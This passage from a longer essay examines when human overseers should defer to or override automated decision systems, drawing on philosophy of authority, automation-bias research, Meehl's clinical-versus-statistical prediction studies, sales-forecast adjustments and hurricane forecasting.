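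People can override an authority when it makes a clear mistake and still benefit from relying on it, because they can spot clear mistakes without redoing its work. An exception for large mistakes would remove that benefit, since finding them could mean checking every calculation.

Suppose a welfare system bills someone for a month that came before their first benefits claim. The overseer can cancel that notice even if the amount is only $20, because the dates make the error plain. Another notice may be $5,000 too high and show nothing unusual. Raz's distinction suggests that the overseer shouldn't recalculate every notice to find such errors, but the harm they do still matters. The agency could hold every bill above a certain amount until someone has recalculated it. Holding a bill would be a veto, which needs less certainty than replacing the bill with a different one.

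Perry points out that a clear mistake has two features, and one can occur without the other. It is easy to notice that something may be wrong, and people who notice can be fairly certain that it is. A pharmacist will quickly spot a dose twice the usual size, for instance, but may not know whether this patient needs it. Perry thinks certainty should determine when deference ends, and calls the required level of certainty the epistemic threshold. This threshold can be lower than complete certainty. If the authority is only moderately better than the person deferring to it, and sometimes erratic, that person may do best by deferring until they are fairly sure it is wrong. A lower threshold takes more time, since they must examine the authority's reasoning more often and more closely.

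Courts use such thresholds when they review specialised tribunals. Under a reasonableness test, a judge who thinks a tribunal's decision was wrong still lets it stand unless it was unreasonable. Perry interprets this as a test of how strongly the judge believes that the tribunal made a mistake. Courts can set the threshold differently for different questions, and they usually substitute their own answer only where they are better placed than the tribunal. Similarly, a welfare agency could let caseworkers reject a fraud score only when they are convinced it is unreasonable, but let them decide for themselves whether a claimant's explanation is believable. This rule would work only if caseworkers were usually right when they felt strongly that a score was wrong.

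### Weighing an expert's word

Zagzebski extended Raz's view from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). If someone conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing an expert than by working it out themselves, the expert's word should replace their other reasons on that question. They remain aware of those reasons but stop counting them. Zagzebski sees no loss of autonomy in this, because people who govern their own beliefs well will recognise when someone else is better placed to judge.

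Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else. One of her objections to replacement is that a person who sets aside everything they know about a subject has nothing left by which to recognise an expert's claim as absurd. Zagzebski replies with the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient is more confident that this is too many than that the doctor is a good guide, so the doctor loses their authority. Lackey answers that comparing the doctor's instruction with what the patient already knows is just weighing evidence.

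Lackey seems right about this. An overseer who is supposed to notice malfunctions needs enough independent knowledge to recognise an absurd output. Lackey adds that people who rely entirely on an authority miss chances to gather evidence and reason about it, so they have little else to rely on if they later reject the authority. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz lets people form their own judgement as long as they don't act on it. But Hatzistavrou, in *The deliberative and epistemic dimension of legitimate authoritative directives*, argues that a legitimate directive also rules out one kind of reasoning, similar to reconsidering a decision already made. An overseer who followed that stricter view would have less practice at spotting errors.

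Lackey also thinks people can do better than the rats by following an authority unless they are certain it is wrong, or unless they know it is. People who override an authority only when they know it is wrong will never do so mistakenly, because nobody can know something false. But they can't apply this rule directly, since mistaken certainty can feel just like knowledge. Overriding the authority when certain it is wrong improves yes-or-no decisions only if people with that certainty are right more than half the time.

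Zagzebski and Lackey would both reject the 4,000 pills, but they disagree about the more common case in which a system's decision merely looks doubtful. Zagzebski would have the overseer set the doubt aside as long as the system remains an authority. Lackey would have the overseer weigh the doubt against the system's record, even if the record usually outweighs it.

### Systems that cannot answer questions

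In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist has a day off when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague reviews them and has time to tell her only that the patient has pancreatic cancer. She passes this correct diagnosis on to the patient. Lackey accepts that the oncologist may know the diagnosis, but argues that she isn't in a position to state it as an expert, because she can't answer questions about it. An overseer who announces a risk score without knowing what it is based on has the same problem.

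Raz's test doesn't require an authority to explain itself, since people might do better by following one that never gives reasons. But Raz also requires that people can know the authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, and takes it to mean that people can form reliable beliefs about the authority's legitimacy. If a system can't explain its decisions, those beliefs have to rest on other evidence.

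Ferrario and colleagues argue that past performance and other signs of reliability, such as stable results after updates and competent users, can help to justify accepting the output of a person and an AI working together. The same kinds of evidence could make an unexplained system an authority for its overseer, provided someone checks its results separately for different types of case, because good average performance may hide high error rates for some groups. Without an explanation or a record that anyone can check, the overseer has little basis for treating a system as an authority. Even a well-documented system leaves Matilda's problem unsolved, because an overseer who can show that the system is usually right still can't explain its decision to the person affected.

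### The duty to judge

Automation bias is usually treated as a source of errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that it can also be a moral failure, and distinguishes two forms. In weak automation bias, the overseer follows the system without checking accessible evidence against its decision, which is often negligent. In strong automation bias, the overseer has seen the evidence and follows the system anyway.

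Jovchevski and colleagues think strong automation bias defeats the purpose of having an overseer in decisions with grave consequences. The overseer is there to judge, and must be able to justify the decision by the facts of the case. The system's usual reliability explains why the overseer trusted it, but doesn't justify what they did to this particular person. The researchers consider an error caused by this bias morally worse than the same error by a fully autonomous system, because the overseer was supposed to ensure that someone exercised judgement.

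This conflicts with Raz, who thinks an authority's reliability can be the right reason to follow it. In one of Jovchevski and colleagues' examples, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data under-represents gig workers, but follows the rating because of the system's good general record. The officer should have been more cautious, but Raz could agree with that, since there was a specific reason to doubt the system's competence in this case. An officer with only a vague hunch would be a harder case. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, for example where a system reliably does much better than people, who can't verify its work.

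Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that strong automation bias undermines the overseer's autonomy. Suppose a radiologist sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient with a significant smoking history. The radiologist judges that it is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because the system classifies it as benign. The radiologist seems to be acting against their own belief. But a radiologist who thinks "I read this as cancer, but the system is right more often than I am" isn't being inconsistent. They concede that their argument from inconsistency doesn't cover every case, and add that autonomous people must be able to revise their trust. Someone who keeps deferring while evidence of the system's errors piles up may no longer be revising theirs.

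That requirement is compatible with deferring by default. An overseer can let most decisions stand, record disagreements, find out who was right, and trust the system less if it keeps being wrong. But the duty to judge requires some power to reject a decision, because without it the overseer's judgement can't change anything.

Institutions can discourage people from using that power. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom didn't think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this lowered their professional risk. In the United States, doctors who want to prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, may worry about being labelled overprescribers or even losing their licences. Requiring overseers to justify every departure at length can also discourage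 those who have good reasons. A short written reason may be a fair compromise, since it gives a reviewer something to check without making disagreement a burden.

### The moral crumple zone

Institutions often keep a person in the process so that someone is accountable. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how this can go wrong. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

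A caseworker who has to approve 400 payment decisions a day has about a minute for each, too little to check the figures. When a decision is wrong, the agency can point to the caseworker's approval. In this case, the power to override makes accountability worse, because it draws attention away from the managers who chose the system and set the workload.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a negligent overseer from a scapegoat by whether evidence against the system's output was accessible. Evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the right expertise for the role could recognise, without unreasonable burden, that it contradicts the system. They apply this test to Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to list possible targets in Gaza. Evidence they cite suggests that analysts often approved targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes within a few seconds. Where analysts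 had no time to verify the output, the researchers do not blame automation bias for the deaths that followed. They call these cases wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, which places responsibility on whoever set up the process.

Accountability is a good reason to give overseers the power to override, but only if they also have the time and information to use it. If they don't, an institution would do better to hold responsible the official who chose the system and its cut-offs. That official can explain why the institution uses a certain rule, but only someone who has reviewed the case can explain a particular decision about a person. This review could take place after the decision takes effect.

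### Hearing objections before or after

Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks it also matters whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. Some data protection laws give people a right to contest certain automated decisions.

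A right to object is compatible with a default of either deference or intervention. It requires someone with the power to change the decision, but they could use that power at a hearing beforehand or on appeal. The choice of default depends on what the person affected loses while they wait. An agency can repay a wrongly collected debt with interest, but a court can't give back a week in jail. So the same right could support deference for small debts, with appeals afterwards, and intervention for detention. Collecting a debt is closer to detention if it leaves someone unable to pay the rent, because they may lose their home before a refund arrives.

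Appeals also miss some errors. People rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour, and those who are wrongly treated may lack the time or money to object. Reviewers can also defer to earlier decisions. Suppose a caseworker lets the system's decision stand unless it is clearly wrong, and a tribunal lets the caseworker's decision stand unless it is unreasonable. A plausible mistake could survive both stages without anyone working out the right answer. An appeal can replace an earlier review only if the person hearing it decides the case afresh.

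### Mercy and individual treatment

An official who shows mercy accepts that someone owes a debt or deserves a penalty, and reduces it anyway. Making the system more accurate doesn't remove the need for mercy, because the official isn't correcting a mistake. Mercy requires a power to depart from correct decisions, but only to make them more lenient. An agency could let its staff waive debts without letting them increase any. Mercy can also come later, as a pardon does, though by then the person may have served part of the sentence. The main objection is unfairness, since officials may show more mercy to people who resemble them or who plead well.

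The demand to treat people as individuals can mean that a decision should reflect the facts that distinguish a person from others with the same score. An institution could meet this demand by giving the system more facts, so the demand supports an override only when the overseer has facts that the system lacks.

It can also mean that a human should consider the person's case, whatever the result. Jovchevski and colleagues draw on the debate about autonomous weapons, in which critics argue that letting machines decide whom to kill shows a lack of respect for human dignity, because machines can't appreciate the value of human life. This is a strong reason to require human judgement before a lethal strike, since an appeal would come too late, but a much weaker reason to require it for a parking fine, which a driver can contest afterwards.

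Human attention doesn't guarantee individual treatment, however. A judge who detains a defendant because "people with this kind of history usually run" also treats the defendant as a member of a class. The judge's rule may be harder to inspect than the algorithm's, because it exists only in the judge's head. To do better, the judge would have to notice something about this defendant that the general pattern misses, and be right about such things often enough to outweigh the mistakes.

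## Expert judgement compared with statistical rules

For about a century, psychologists have tested whether experts can predict better than a general rule by noticing what is special about a case. In a typical study, an expert and a statistical rule each predict something about the same people, such as who will break parole, and the researchers later count how often each was right. The rules did well enough that these results became the first empirical argument for deference.

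The American psychologist Paul Meehl brought the early studies together in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl distinguished two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical judgement, an expert considers the facts and forms an impression. In statistical prediction, a formula or a table of past cases turns the facts into an answer, and anyone who applies it correctly gets the same one. The facts can include human observations, such as an expert's interview notes. Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

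### The early studies

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of parole in Illinois. He listed 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, and counted how many were in each man's favour. According to Recht, 86% of the men this count marked as likely to succeed did so, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Of the men it marked as likely to fail, 51% failed, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The count also produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided.

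*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1943 study in which Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' first-year grades with those of a statistical rule. The rule used only school grades and an aptitude test. The counsellors had both, plus several other tests, an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and books in the home, and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the rule's for women and less accurate for men.

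By 1954, Meehl had found about 20 studies comparing experts with statistical rules. He counted one of them in the experts' favour, but later researchers found a statistical error in it. With that error corrected, the rule did at least as well as the experts in every study. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 studies in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), and the pattern had hardly changed.

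### A count of 136 studies

William Grove and colleagues published the largest count in 2000, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 136 comparisons between experts and rules in health and human behaviour. The experts included doctors, social workers and members of parole boards. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the rule was clearly better in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 65. One side counted as clearly better if its advantage was at least about as large as being right 60% of the time rather than 50%. On average the rules were about 10% more accurate.

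Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which experts regularly outperformed statistical rules and didn't find one. The eight studies in which experts did better had no obvious features in common, and experts with more training or experience did little better against the rules than others. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the rule used and more, and in none did the rule have more than the experts. The experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, although one might expect an interview to help them notice things a form leaves out.

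In nearly half the studies, however, experts and rules performed about equally well. Grove and Meehl count these ties in favour of the rule because rules are usually cheaper. A court that also wants a person to be accountable for its decisions could just as reasonably count them in favour of the judge.

The meta-analysis is also limited as evidence about overriding. Grove and colleagues left out comparisons in which experts could decline to predict the hard cases while the rule had to predict them all. This made the comparison fair, but a good overseer does choose which cases to act on. The less accurate overseer in the earlier example would do worse than the system in such a study, but could still improve its decisions by overriding only in clear cases. To find out whether experts can do that, researchers have to show them the rule's answer and see what they change.

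*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes differences between doctors and rules in missed diagnoses and false alarms mainly to different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A doctor who misses fewer cases than the rule but sends more healthy patients for tests may therefore be more worried about missing a case, rather than more skilled at diagnosis.

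### Why simple rules do well

People who see the same case twice often judge it differently, perhaps because they are tired or have just seen a much worse case. A formula gives a fact the same weight every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis in which this consistency explained much of the advantage of statistical rules over expert judgement.

Inconsistency worsens a judge's Brier score, a measure of forecast error in which lower is better. Suppose 30% of the defendants with a certain record miss court. Recht shows that the best forecast for people with identical data is the group's actual rate. A forecast of 30% for everyone scores 0.21 on average. A judge who says 10% on good days and 50% on bad ones scores 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%. But if half the group has a 10% risk and the other half a 50% risk, and the judge can tell which is which, the same two forecasts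 score 0.17. The judge has to put three-quarters of the defendants in the correct half to match the rule's 0.21.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found a sign of inconsistency in expert judgement by building a statistical model of each expert. Twenty-nine clinicians read personality test profiles and judged whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave each of the 11 scores, then used those weights to make predictions. In 26 of the 29 cases, the model was more accurate than its clinician. Since each model was based only on its clinician's own judgements, Kahneman and Klein conclude that the clinicians must have been applying their own rules inconsistently.

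Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked whether even the experts' weights mattered. Dawes and a colleague took the data from this study and others, put the variables on a common scale, and gave them random weights that each counted in the right direction. They also tried equal weights. The figures below are correlations with actual outcomes, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none.

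| Prediction | Experts or other judges | Models of those judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, tested on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
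| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges in all four rows and beat weights fitted to data in three. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes says they become worth using only with 15 or 20 past cases for each variable. Equal weights do not always do better, as the first row shows, and Grove and Meehl found that adding up raw scores worked less well than properly weighted formulas.

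Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what information to consider but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did predict survival. An overseer who keeps noticing a relevant factor that the system doesn't use might therefore do more good by getting it added to the system's inputs than by repeatedly overriding decisions.

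### Broken legs

Meehl allowed for exceptions. Suppose a table of past behaviour gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but someone learns that Glotz has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would disregard the table and predict that Glotz will stay at home.

The table leaves out broken legs because past Fridays include too few of them, so better statistics would not have helped. A broken leg is also easy to verify, and its consequence is clear without a theory of Glotz's personality. These features make the override safe, but most of the reasons experts give for departing from a rule lack them. For example, a clinician who senses that a parole applicant is being evasive can be wrong about both the evasiveness and what it predicts.

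A few poorly justified overrides can cancel the gain from a good one. The table will be right on about 90 of every 100 Fridays when it predicts a trip to the cinema. Overriding it for the broken leg raises this to 91. Suppose the overseer also overrides it on five Fridays when Glotz looks tired, and Glotz goes anyway on four of them. The total falls to 88, which is two fewer than if the overseer had never overridden the table.

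Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that experts find too many exceptions to statistical rules. They describe a study by Leli and Filskov in which clinicians diagnosed progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A statistical rule identified 83% of new cases correctly. Working from the same test results, experienced clinicians got 58% right and inexperienced ones 63%. Other clinicians also saw the rule's conclusion and could accept or reject it. Among these, the experienced clinicians got 75% right and the inexperienced ones 68%. Seeing the rule's conclusion helped both groups, but they would have done better still by always accepting it.

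Those clinicians had no facts that the rule lacked. Their result is good evidence against overriding a system because one reads the same data differently, but it provides little evidence about overseers who have private information. Meehl's test applies to both kinds of override. When a clinician insists that this case is different, Meehl answers, "Why should we care whether you think this one is different", and proposes checking how often such claims have been right. Dawes suggests that clinicians could keep the necessary records themselves by writing down their predictions before they learn the outcome. Otherwise they will tend to remember only the exceptions they identified correctly.

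People also abandon rules that make visible mistakes. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had been found to do better. The staff could have corrected the obvious errors and kept the formula for everything else.

### Objections to the comparisons

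Critics object that researchers limited the experts, like the rule, to facts that fit on a form. This is true of some studies, but experts usually had more information than the rule and still weren't more accurate. Faust (1989), in *Data integration in legal evaluations*, adds that more data doesn't necessarily make experts more accurate, and that people often struggle to see patterns among even two or three variables. This reply to the critics is weaker for rare, decisive facts, because a study of a few hundred ordinary cases may contain none and so can't show whether experts would have used one well.

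A related complaint is that the researchers chose the wrong experts. In response, Dawes cites how individual experts performed. Only 5 of Goldberg's 29 clinicians beat the equal-weight formula, and none beat the best-fitting one. When 43 bank loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt, only 9 did better than predictions based solely on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities. Critics who think better experts exist would have to identify them, and Dawes notes that they had already had 25 years to do so.

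Researchers also chose outcomes they could measure soon, such as first-year grades, although a university may care more about who becomes a good psychologist 20 years later. Dawes replies that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody has given a reason why experts' predictions should lose accuracy more slowly than a formula's. This is a fair answer if the official is trying to predict a long-term outcome, but not if the official has a different aim, such as mercy, which none of these studies scored.

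Recht argues that when predictions are scored by their average success, the best policy is to give everyone with the same recorded data the prediction that fits their group, which is what a statistical rule does. Recht calls this a rigged game, and thinks that a person facing a decision cares more about their own case than about the average. But an institution that decides thousands of cases can't ignore how many it gets wrong. An expert can also still outscore the rule by using facts it lacks, like the judge who could tell the 10% risks from the 50% ones.

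The most important objection for oversight is that a rule can go out of date. It relies on new cases resembling old ones, and Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades even though they lose their value within years. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason. Experience goes out of date too, so a change in the world doesn't automatically favour the expert. But someone has to notice the change, and Kahneman and Klein agree that people should keep supervising algorithms for this purpose. A supervisor would compare the rule's recent predictions with outcomes and stop using the rule if they no longer matched. This requires monitoring the rule's overall record, but doesn't give the supervisor a reason to second-guess each decision.

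### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition. As a young officer in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that the interviews predicted almost nothing. Klein, by contrast, studied people whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders who sensed that a building was about to collapse. His fellow researchers also found nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests did.

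Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings and sick infants provide such cues, even when the expert can't name them. Kahneman and Klein doubt that individual share prices do, because traders would already have acted on any public sign of a price rise. Long-term political forecasting also fails the first condition.

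They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. People feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is thin or repetitive. Experts are better at recognising that a case is unusual than at telling which of their intuitions are sound. "I have never seen readings like these" is therefore a more useful warning from an overseer than "I'm certain the system is wrong". It is a better reason to veto the system's decision or examine the case more closely than to replace that decision with another.

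Much of an anaesthetist's job meets both conditions, because patients' bodies respond to drugs in fairly regular ways and an anaesthetist who gives too much of a drug will see the blood pressure fall within minutes. After thousands of operations, an anaesthetist who feels that something is wrong with a patient has good reason to act, even if the monitor looks normal. But they may have no special skill at predicting which patients will have memory problems months later, because that feedback comes late if at all. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it.

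A bail judge is in a much worse position to develop reliable intuition. Whether someone misses court depends on events that are hard to foresee, such as a lost job or a missed bus. Months may pass before the judge hears the result, if anyone reports it, and the judge never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done. A survey that Kahneman and Klein cite lists court judges among the professionals who tend to perform poorly, along with clinical psychologists and college admissions officers. Twenty years of experience can make a judge more confident without improving the judge's predictions. A verified fact, such as a defendant's written threat to a witness, can still justify an override because its value doesn't depend on the judge's intuition.

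Child-welfare screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect an agency should investigate. They hear little about the calls they turn away unless someone reports the family again. Feedback on the calls they pass on can mislead them, because investigators may find problems that they would also have found in many homes nobody reported. Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case of misleading feedback, in which an early 20th-century doctor seemed able to predict which patients would get typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he predicted. A screener's hunch about long-term risk should therefore count for little. But a screener who suspects that a caller has confused two children can check within minutes, and after enough such calls may become good at noticing the signs.

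A statistical rule won't necessarily do well where conditions are poor for expert intuition. Kahneman and Klein would use a rule only with a suitable list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar past cases and little chance that changing conditions will make the rule obsolete. Child-welfare agencies may struggle to measure the outcome reliably, because abuse can go undiscovered. If the screener and the rule both predict poorly, an agency has little reason to defer to either and may do better to spend its money on finding out more about the family.

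### From formulas to present AI systems

The evidence about people also applies to their use of present AI systems. Judges and doctors are no more consistent when a language model advises them than when a formula does, and they get feedback no sooner. An institution can still apply Meehl's test by recording each override and checking whether it helped.

The formulas' record of success doesn't automatically carry over to language models. Most of the rules in these studies answered one narrow question and had been checked against known outcomes. A language model that drafts a treatment plan does the kind of open-ended work that Meehl left to clinicians, and 63 wins by formulas are not evidence that its plan is better than a doctor's. It may also lack the formulas' main advantage, consistency, since many language models can give different answers to the same question if someone rewords it or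 asks again. An equal-weight formula from 1979 still gives the same answers today, but a language model's earlier results may no longer apply after its developer updates it.

AI systems also change what counts as a broken leg. A formula with 11 inputs can't take account of a twelfth fact, so an overseer can tell from the list of inputs what it missed. Recht observes that language models can now process detailed health records, so a model might use a note about the leg to adjust its prediction. This should leave fewer cases in which the overseer knows something the system hasn't taken into account. But it also makes those cases harder to recognise, because the overseer can't tell from the file whether the note affected the prediction. An overseer could test this by running the case again without the note. If the prediction stays the same, the model may have missed the fact or given it little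 weight, and the overseer has a specific reason to look further.

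## What happens when people adjust forecasts

Meehl's test for the claim that a particular case is different was to count how often such claims had been right. Forecasting offices can do this easily because they have both the system's forecast and the one a person replaced it with, and within days or weeks they have the actual figure, which shows whether the change helped.

### Sales planners

Manufacturers and shops forecast sales of each product to decide how much to make or order. Software usually produces a first forecast from past sales, and staff then adjust it for events missing from the sales data, such as a coming promotion. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues compared 66,068 of these forecasts with actual sales at a retailer and three companies that made medicines, food and household goods. They published a later version as *Effective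 forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009).

The manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of the monthly forecasts. The retailer's planners changed 8% of the weekly forecasts in one product group and 14% in another. The table shows the results of these adjustments. An adjustment went in the right direction if planners raised a forecast that was too low or lowered one that was too high. An adjustment was large if it was above the median for that company and direction. The typical error is the median gap between forecast and sales, as a percentage of sales.

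| Adjustment | Small ones in the right direction | Large ones in the right direction | Typical error before | Typical error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers raise the forecast | 55% | 74% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers lower it | 63% | 79% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer raises it | 36% | 61% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer lowers it | 77% | 82% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering forecasts improved accuracy at both the manufacturers and the retailer. When the manufacturers raised forecasts, the typical error fell slightly, but the average error rose from 29% to 40% because some of the increases were far too big. At the retailer, raising forecasts doubled the typical error. The forecasts its planners raised hadn't needed raising, since they were too high about as often as they were too low. After the change, they were typically 39% above actual sales.

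The retailer's planners adjusted forecasts much less often than the manufacturers' planners, but they were no better at choosing which ones to adjust. An institution that makes overrides rare therefore can't assume that the remaining ones will be good.

Fildes and colleagues think optimism explains much of the difference in results between raising and lowering forecasts. People who plan a promotion tend to expect it to work, and sales and marketing staff attended the meetings where the forecasts were settled. In an earlier survey of product managers at a multinational company, 92% thought that office politics influenced their forecasts. Another reason is that nobody can lower a forecast below zero, which limits the damage from a mistaken cut, but people can raise one by any amount.

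### Direction and size

Large adjustments were more often in the right direction than small ones and improved accuracy more. Fildes and colleagues take the size of an adjustment as a sign of how reliable planners thought their information was. A planner who has heard that a supermarket will run a half-price offer might add 40% to the forecast, while one with a vague feeling that the product is doing well might add 5%.

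Small adjustments have little to offer even when they are right slightly more often than wrong. Suppose a planner moves a forecast by d units and never goes past the true figure. A move in the right direction reduces the error by d, and a move in the wrong direction increases it by d. If q is the chance of choosing the right direction, the average improvement is

qd − (1 − q)d = d(2q − 1).

A manufacturer's planner who adds 5 units to a forecast, with a 55% chance of moving it in the right direction, improves the forecast by half a unit on average, which may not justify the time spent in a meeting. At the retailer, where small increases were in the right direction only 36% of the time, the same increase would make the forecast 1.4 units worse on average.

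Planners also have to get the size of an adjustment right. If the software predicts sales of 100 and the true figure is 120, any new forecast between 100 and 140 is an improvement. A planner who correctly expects higher sales but enters 150 makes the forecast worse. At the manufacturers, about a third of the increases were in the right direction but too small, a third in the right direction but too large, and a third in the wrong direction. The increases that were too small necessarily reduced the error, while those that were too large raised it on average.

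Knowing that a forecast is too low therefore does not justify every higher replacement. A planner who wants to raise a forecast from 100 to 150 could raise it to 125 instead, which would halve the error added if the forecast should not have been raised. Halving the adjustment makes less sense for reductions, because nearly half of those were already too small.

### Adjusting without new information

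The planners may have been adjusting for the wrong reasons. In laboratory studies that Fildes and colleagues review, people changed statistical forecasts even when they had no extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random ups and downs. In one experiment, people kept making changes even when they were shown on screen that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. When people had reliable information about a special event, their adjustments usually helped.

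At the manufacturers, a third of the adjustments that followed one in the wrong direction were also in the wrong direction, and for increases the figure was 43%. Bad timing does not seem to explain all of these errors, because if a promotion had simply started a month late, the planners' next adjustment should usually have been correct. The planners also failed to learn enough from recent mistakes. At the retailer, a forecast that was too high one week tended to be too high the next.

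Some of the planners were working with poor software. The retailer's errors would have been smaller if it had assumed that each week's sales would equal the previous week's. Its planners may have been correcting bad forecasts instead of adding news about the market. If so, the company needed better software more than better planners, and the planners could have used their time better by showing that the system was failing.

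### Hurricane forecasters

Weather forecasters get the quick, regular feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition. The US National Hurricane Center predicts each storm's position and strength up to five days ahead and issues a new forecast every six hours. Its forecasters study the output of many computer models before making the official forecast, so comparing that forecast with the models shows what people add.

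Conventional models simulate the physics of the atmosphere. Consensus models combine the results of several others, sometimes giving more weight to those with better records. In 2025 the centre also began using AI models in its daily work, including one from Google DeepMind that learns from past weather. The centre's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares all these models on the same forecasts. The table shows the average distance, in nautical miles, between the storm's predicted and actual positions.

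| Forecast for 2025 | Atlantic, 1 day ahead | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official forecast, by people | 31 | 81 | 169 | 53 | 112 |
| Google DeepMind | 26 | 67 | 173 | 45 | 87 |
| Weighted consensus of models | 31 | 87 | 162 | 57 | 121 |
| European physics model | 38 | 103 | 175 | 71 | 136 |
| US physics model | 46 | 129 | 362 | 78 | 159 |
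| Past storms and current motion only | 89 | 294 | 429 | 231 | 404 |

The forecasters did much better than either physics model at most of these ranges and about as well as the consensus. Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, shows how they can help. According to Gizmodo, the US model kept predicting that the storm would turn out to sea, and its five-day error averaged over 500 miles. The forecasters had other models to compare and didn't follow it. Slides from NOAA, the centre's parent agency, show that their five-day error was about half their recent average.

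But the centre's forecasters would usually have done better in 2025 by copying DeepMind's track forecast. Its three-day error in the Atlantic was 18% smaller than theirs. Nobody could have been sure of this at the start of the season, when the model had no operational record at the centre, and choosing the best model in hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was. The model also missed the season's first few storms.

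By 2026 the forecasters had a season's evidence on DeepMind's model. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model's track errors up to 6 September were still smaller than those of the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. In October, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the model predicted from the outset that Hurricane Isaias would strike the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially forecast a track towards Louisiana.

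Some of the forecasters' extra error is deliberate, because they change their forecasts gradually to keep them stable. Models can shift a storm's predicted path back and forth every few hours, and an official who has to order an evacuation needs a forecast that doesn't jump around. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell were the most accurate available, but Lowry notes that they initially moved around far more than the official ones. Stability is a reasonable aim, but it is different from accuracy, and an office could pursue it without case-by-case judgement by averaging the model's last few forecasts. Comparing the forecasters' predictions with such an average would show how much of their extra error comes from caution.

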